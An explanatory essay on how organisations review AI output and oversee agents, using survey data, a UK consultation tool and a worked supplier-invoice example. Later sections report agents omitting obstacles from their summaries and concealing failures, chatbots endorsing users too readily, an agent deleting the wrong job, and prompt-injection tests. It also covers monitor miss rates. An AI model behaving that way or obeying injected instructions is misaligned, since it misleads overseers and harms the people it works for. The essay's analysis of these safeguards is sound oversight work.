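A small retailer won't have three departments, but its reviewers can still talk to the people who maintain the system. In the theoretical essay *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on reviewers' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. Banks also cites a finding that leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did on average. A reviewer who takes a doubtful case to a chatbot instead of a colleague is therefore less likely to hear that their first impression was wrong. Reviewers could spend half an hour a week comparing difficult cases with whoever manages the vendor.

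### What companies say they do

In a mid-2024 McKinsey survey, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share, 30% according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries and published the results in *The state of AI* in March 2025. It sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in showing that well-managed AI pays, but that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate either figure.

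Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to report full review. Deloitte and KPMG, whose reports contained invented sources, are in the same industry, though the survey doesn't show whether either firm took part. An employee who reads a whole report without looking up its citations has arguably reviewed all of it, so a respondent could honestly report full review at a firm that publishes false references.

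McKinsey's later surveys cover a slightly different question. *McKinsey’s State Of AI* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in the November 2025 edition, 65% of "high performers" had defined processes for human validation, compared with 23% of other organisations. High performers are the roughly 6% of respondents who credit AI with significant value and at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit. Wilkinson also reports that 51% of respondents' organisations had experienced at least one negative consequence of AI, and 30% had experienced one from inaccuracy.

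The newest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,719 people in May and June and again found that high performers had more often determined how and when outputs need human review. There were only 92 high performers, classified by their own estimates of profit. Well-run companies may both profit from AI and write down their procedures, without the procedures causing the profit. Companies with such procedures may also have decided that most outputs don't need review. The report gives no figure for how much output companies check, so it can't show whether checking has become more or less common as models have improved.

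*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of employees, which can show what they do at work in a way that surveys of managers can't. University of Melbourne researchers conducted the study with KPMG, which sells audits and business advice, including advice on managing AI. The study covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. It found that 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy.

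The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025) gives the survey item as whether people had "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". That could include somebody who once accepted a suggested email subject line, so the result doesn't show that two thirds of workers never check, although people often quote it that way. The share was 51% in New Zealand. The same team's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025) reports 57% in Australia, where 59% also said that they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The figures on mistakes are more worrying than the figures on checking, because leaving a trivial output unchecked can be sensible.

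The McKinsey and Melbourne results are consistent if many companies have review rules that employees follow only some of the time. A manager who reports full review may be describing the rule. The log would show whether employees follow it, provided the log records how long each review took.

### A government tool and an insurer

Few organisations publish figures on how they review a model's output. The UK government has done so for Consult, a tool its staff built to sort the public's written responses to policy proposals. The tool proposes themes, officials check and refine them, and the tool then assigns each response to one or more themes. DSIT, the UK's technology department, gives the example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, where the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

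Consult's first live use was on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Experts also reviewed every response by hand, according to a UK government press release. According to the evaluation summary *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, reviewers made no changes to 60% of the responses and spent a median of 23 seconds on each. Most of their changes involved a few themes, which suggests that officials could find and correct the difficult themes before the tool sorts everything else. The changes hardly affected how the themes ranked, which mattered most for the policy.

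*Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Horton, 2025) describes a later, much larger use of Consult. The tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At 23 seconds each, reading 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours. If the 22 hours are total staff time, the experts could have read only about 3,400 responses at that speed, or 7%, so they must have checked either a sample of the responses or the themes.

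That is a reasonable change for this task. A few misfiled responses rarely alter a ranking based on thousands, and officials can sort the responses again if they find a problem. The stakes were still high, because the review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. The main danger is that the tool files an unusual but important objection under a common theme, where nobody reads it. A random sample of 7% would miss a single objection of that kind 93% of the time, so officials would need to search for unusual responses separately.

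The reported accuracy also needs careful interpretation. According to Public Sector Executive, Consult matched expert groups' analysis 83% of the time, while two groups of experts agreed with each other only 55% of the time. When experts disagree that often, many of their corrections reflect different readings of a response rather than errors by the tool. The Scottish reviewers could also see Consult's themes before deciding whether to change them, so they may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

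The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute dealt with this problem by testing a similar tool in two ways. They compared the tool's analysis with that of people who hadn't seen its output, and then ran a live pilot in which reviewers could see and amend the output. If reviewers agree with a tool much more often in the second test than people did in the first, they are probably deferring to it. Any company could run both tests on a few hundred outputs before deciding how much to check.

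Private companies reveal much less. In the Oxford podcast, Shah described an insurer that uses agents to handle claims, partly so that customers can explain themselves in their own language. Separate AI systems monitor the agents, and the insurer uses the results to decide which risks need more of its employees' attention. Shah said that the insurer now helps some customers faster, but did not name the company or give error rates, and Accenture sells advice on such systems. The reasoning is the same as for checking the riskiest fifth. Its success depends on the monitoring systems making different mistakes from the agents.

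### Who takes the blame?

When something goes wrong, the reviewer named in the log is the easiest person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it, and the technology's reputation is protected.

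One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane, but they misunderstood what was happening. The plane fell into the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the manufacturer knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on that model, though not yet on that plane. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

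In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a person, and Uber's system had switched off the car's own automatic braking. Soon afterwards, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. In the podcast, Johann Laux said that the driver had been streaming a television show and was given all the blame. He asked why anybody had designed such a boring job and whether Uber had checked for phones, though he didn't excuse the driver.

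The office equivalent is an employee who has to approve 300 replies a day. If one reply promises a customer the wrong refund, the log shows who clicked "approve", but not that the employee had less than two minutes to read it, unless the company also records workloads and review times.

Elish does not think that operators always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the press reported the accidents. A company can similarly protect its reviewers by finding out what caused an error before deciding who was responsible.

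These are dramatic accidents with physical machines, and Elish writes about how the public and the press assign blame, not about how often employers punish reviewers. In the cases of invented citations at Deloitte and KPMG, public criticism fell mainly on the firms. But outsiders seldom learn what happens to employees afterwards, so those cases are weak evidence that reviewers escape punishment.

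Defenders of naming a responsible person reply that companies would otherwise not invest in review at all. If everybody is responsible for the assistant's replies, they argue, no manager has a reason to spend money on checking them. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, provides some support. Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored 2.6 on McKinsey's scale of how developed their safeguards are, and those without one scored 1.8. But governance is one of the five things the scale measures, so naming an owner may raise the score directly. Companies that take the risks seriously may also be more likely to name an owner and to pay for safeguards.

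A company can also benefit from naming a reviewer even if it doesn't pay for proper review. Laux pointed out that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human isn't effective. So naming a reviewer can reassure customers and give them somebody to blame later, whether or not that person has time to check the system's output.

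The defenders' argument is much stronger when the named person controls the budget. An employee who has 300 replies to approve has reason to worry about being blamed, but the threat of blame doesn't give them the means to improve the system. Under Canada's directive, responsibility lies with the senior official in charge of the programme, normally an Assistant Deputy Minister, rather than the officer who handles the case. The retailer could likewise make its head of customer service answerable for the catch rate and the number of replies each reviewer has to read. The reviewers would be answerable only for checking carefully in the time they are given.

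The assistant's log is better evidence of who has the power to stop it than job titles, which are weak evidence. The company can find the last time a reviewer stopped the assistant and ask what happened next to the backlog and to the reviewer. If nobody has ever stopped it, the company can run a drill on a quiet day.

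## What changes when the model acts instead of drafting?

An agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a database search or a payment system. If a reviewer stops an assistant that drafts replies, the unsent drafts do no harm, but an agent may already have changed accounts or paid somebody by the time anyone stops it. Reading the agent's final message isn't enough, because that message can accurately describe a payment that should never have gone out.

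Large companies are adopting agents quickly. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Agents are uncommon within any single function. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the highest share was 12% in IT, followed by 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering.

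### An invoice, step by step

Suppose the furniture retailer uses an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The software around the model gives it a goal, a list of tools and the text of a new invoice. The model produces a request to use a tool, for example to look up an order number. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to produce its next request. This repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of a request.

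| Step | Possible mistake | Can the retailer undo it? | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Misreads the amount on a poor scan | Yes | Compare doubtful scans with the figures |
| Find the order and delivery record | Picks a supplier with a similar name | Yes | Handle invoices with no exact match |
| Settle differences | Accepts a bill for ten chairs when nine arrived | Yes, until payment | Decide what the retailer owes |
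| Record the invoice | Enters it twice | Yes | Check a sample |
| Pay | Sends money to the wrong account | Only if the recipient or a bank cooperates | Approve before release |
| Email the supplier | Reveals another supplier's prices | No | Approve unusual messages |
| Report to the accounts team | Leaves out a problem | Yes | Compare with the bank statement |

A person can also intervene before the first invoice arrives, by deciding what the agent may open, change and spend.

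If the agent gets each of the seven steps right 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 7% of invoices will contain at least one mistake. Later steps will expose some of these mistakes. For example, a misread amount won't match the order. But if the agent picks the wrong supplier, every later step may look consistent with that choice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar example, adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer system, and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

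Agents can also work for a long time before anybody looks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of its stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. In 45 minutes, an invoice agent could repeat a mistake on dozens of invoices.

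### The agent's account of its own work

Few people will read a record of several hundred steps, so most reviewers rely on the agent's summary, which can leave out problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This happened in two of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. On most of the tests, the new models scored about the same as the earlier one. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

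OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The name may be too strong for some cases, but an omission can mislead a reviewer whatever its cause. Suppose the invoice agent finds no delivery record, compares the invoice with the order alone and pays it. Its summary, "matched and paid", is true but gives the accounts team no reason to ask whether the chairs arrived. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites other research in which agents gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

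Telling an agent to report obstacles is easy and evidently helps. OpenAI put its instructions into Codex, so a vendor that builds an invoice agent on the same model may have to write its own. The retailer should also have the software around the agent record every tool request and its result. That record would show that the search for a delivery note returned nothing, and the software could display failed searches next to the summary so nobody would have to read the rest of the record.

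### Hostile instructions in documents

An agent receives its instructions and the documents it works on as the same kind of text, and the model can't always tell them apart. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions in a web page, email or invoice to try to make the agent follow them instead of the user's. An agent that found an order to forward the customer list at the bottom of an invoice might carry it out, whereas a clerk would ask a colleague about it.

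Defences have improved. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios ten times each, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's automated checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a comparable safeguard, failed in 5.83% of attempts. OpenAI updated that safeguard shortly before the results came out, so the comparison may already be out of date.

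Dividing three by 720 gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for Claude's true failure rate on attacks like these. But if the ten repeats of each scenario tend to turn out the same way, there are effectively only 72 separate trials, and the limit is closer to 4%. An agent that reads outsiders' documents should therefore not be able to carry out the most harmful instructions those documents might contain.

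### How developers oversee their agents

Nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample of its business traffic were in software engineering, so most of what researchers know about overseeing agents comes from programmers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily.

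The developers set limits before an agent started, worked out a plan with it, occasionally watched it run and reviewed what it produced. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, which made watching them seem less necessary.

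Most of the checking came at the end, when developers took four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate description of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, summaries and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

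Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is a good reason to rely on tests, provided somebody has checked them, but a weaker reason to rely on the plan, because an agent can depart from it. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is the riskiest of the four shortcuts, given how much expertise protected reviewers in the experiments on wrong advice. Accounts departments have close equivalents to these shortcuts. If the invoice total matches the order total, the amount is probably right, but comparing the totals doesn't check whose bank account the money will go to.

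Some developers checked much more when more was at stake. One approved every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on the code, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. The study can't show how many errors either approach missed, because it relied on what the developers said they did. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

### How approval becomes a habit

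Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of this difference may be because people who dislike agents stop using them long before their 750th session.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between user messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who approve each action can refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also had little to do with risk. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

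By August 2026, users were approving 97% of requests for permission, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people noticed unsafe ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

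The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly, since it sells the automated alternative. But these facts probably don't fully explain such a low catch rate for an obvious danger. The rate also fell during a session, which suggests that repeated approval itself makes people less attentive.

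*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that this is how oversight of agents generally goes wrong. It applies what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. Frequent approvals dull people's attention, and over time they lose the skill to judge the work. The damage could also carry over into later models if developers train them on careless approvals.

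The paper recommends that developers add deliberate pauses at important moments, and that employers rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep using their skills. The retailer could have its accounts clerk process a few invoices by hand each week. The fall in the testers' catch rate supports the claim about attention. The claim about lost skill is based mostly on evidence from older automation and other uses of AI, and may not apply equally to a clerk who already knows the suppliers well. The paper also cites the developer study, but Samir Passi co-wrote both, so they are not fully independent.

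### Limits that work when nobody is watching

The EU AI Act does not class processing supplier invoices as high-risk, so the retailer can largely choose how to control the agent. The simplest protection is to limit the agent's permissions. For example, it could read orders and prepare payments but not change a supplier's bank details. This works whether a bad request comes from a mistake or a hostile document, and it doesn't depend on someone noticing the request.

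Somebody has to adjust narrow permissions whenever the agent's job changes, and people who find them annoying tend to loosen them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing approvals for commands, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything. Permissions also can't distinguish a correct invoice from an incorrect one, so an agent that is allowed to pay bills could pay an incorrect one.

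A spending limit caps the loss when the other controls fail, but the size of that loss depends on how often somebody checks the payments. If the agent can pay out at most €5,000 a day and somebody compares its payments with the orders every week, the retailer can lose at most €25,000 over the five working days before a check. With a monthly check, the maximum is about €105,000. The limit also delays payment of large invoices that are correct, does little about frequent small errors and does not protect against leaked data.

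The retailer can make some actions reversible. Payments could wait in a queue until the next afternoon, and the accounting software could keep the previous version of every record. A reviewer who checks the queue in the morning can then stop a mistaken payment before it goes out. The delay matters if a supplier gives a discount for quick payment, and it only helps if someone checks the queue in time. Some actions can't be reversed at all, such as emailing one supplier's prices to another.

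### Approval only at consequential points

If the agent processes 400 invoices a month, a clerk who approves all seven steps makes 2,800 decisions. A clerk who approves only the payments makes 400. If the clerk reviews only invoices with a new bank account, a missing delivery or an unusually large amount, and these are one invoice in ten, that leaves 40 decisions a month. At ten minutes each, they take less than seven hours.

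People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflected a preference for a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that people caught more errors. Consequential actions are also rare in most agents' work. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure is uncertain because the company used Claude to classify the actions and often couldn't see what its customers' systems did next. The share would be much higher for the invoice agent, because two of its seven steps are payment and email.

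The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide in advance which actions are consequential. A business could leave that decision to the model, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as making sensible assumptions about minor matters but waiting for the user on consequential ones. This is a useful extra precaution, but fixed rules in the software are safer for payments, because an agent that has matched the wrong supplier may not detect the mistake and so may not pause for approval.

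The clerk also decides without having followed the earlier steps. An approval screen that shows only the agent's summary would have the same problem as the final report. The screen should show the invoice, the order and the delivery record side by side, with the bank details taken from the supplier file.

### Automated monitors

A second model can check each action before it takes effect and block the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%) and did equally well in long sessions. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%. Where people approve requests out of habit, this is strong evidence for letting an automated check handle the routine ones.

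A monitor compares less well with a careful person. Anthropic reported that, in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In those misses, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The sample is small, and Anthropic has since improved the check, but the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. In the same test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, the invoice agent would face about 11 needless interruptions a month, which the retailer could easily tolerate.

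Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever customers use it with tools, and says this takes significant computing power. And a monitor finds only the kinds of problems its designers had in mind. One that looks for destructive commands and leaked data isn't designed to block an ordinary payment for ten chairs when only nine arrived. Simple software would catch that error by comparing the invoice with the delivery record.

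### Measuring reliability and oversight together

All these controls take money or somebody's time, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing an agent. Chatrath and colleagues propose READY, a method for testing agents before companies rely on them. It measures how reliable the agent and its reviewers are together, and what that costs. The company sets a reliability target and looks for the cheapest review policy that meets it. In their case study, the agent stated its confidence in each finished case, and a person would review every case where that confidence fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold using 375 cases, then tested it unchanged on another 375.

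The reliability of the whole arrangement is

reliability = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where c is the share of cases that nobody reviews, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Suppose the invoice agent is confident about 700 of 1,000 invoices and gets 95% of them right. It gets 70% of the other 300 right, so without review 875 invoices are correct. If a clerk reviews the doubtful 300 and 90% of them end up correct, the total rises to 935. If only 60% end up correct, it falls to 845, and the retailer would be paying for review that makes things worse.

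Chatrath and colleagues assumed a value of 90% for h, which capped every system's reliability at 90%, however good the agent. But they also calculated the lowest value of h at which a policy still meets its target, and a company can test its own reviewers against that figure.

The cost of human review can change which agent is cheaper. GPT-5.4 needed more human review than Sonnet 5 to reach the same target. At €4 per review, the extra review costs about 38 cents per case, so Sonnet 5 would be no more expensive overall even if it cost that much more to run.

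The method needs several hundred cases with known correct answers. A small retailer may not have that many, although years of paid and corrected invoices would be a good start. The method also depends on the agent being less confident when it is wrong. In the case study, people would review finished work before anybody used it, but an agent that pays invoices as it goes leaves no time for review. For the calculation to apply to invoices, the retailer would have to hold each payment until the software had either accepted the invoice or sent it to the clerk.
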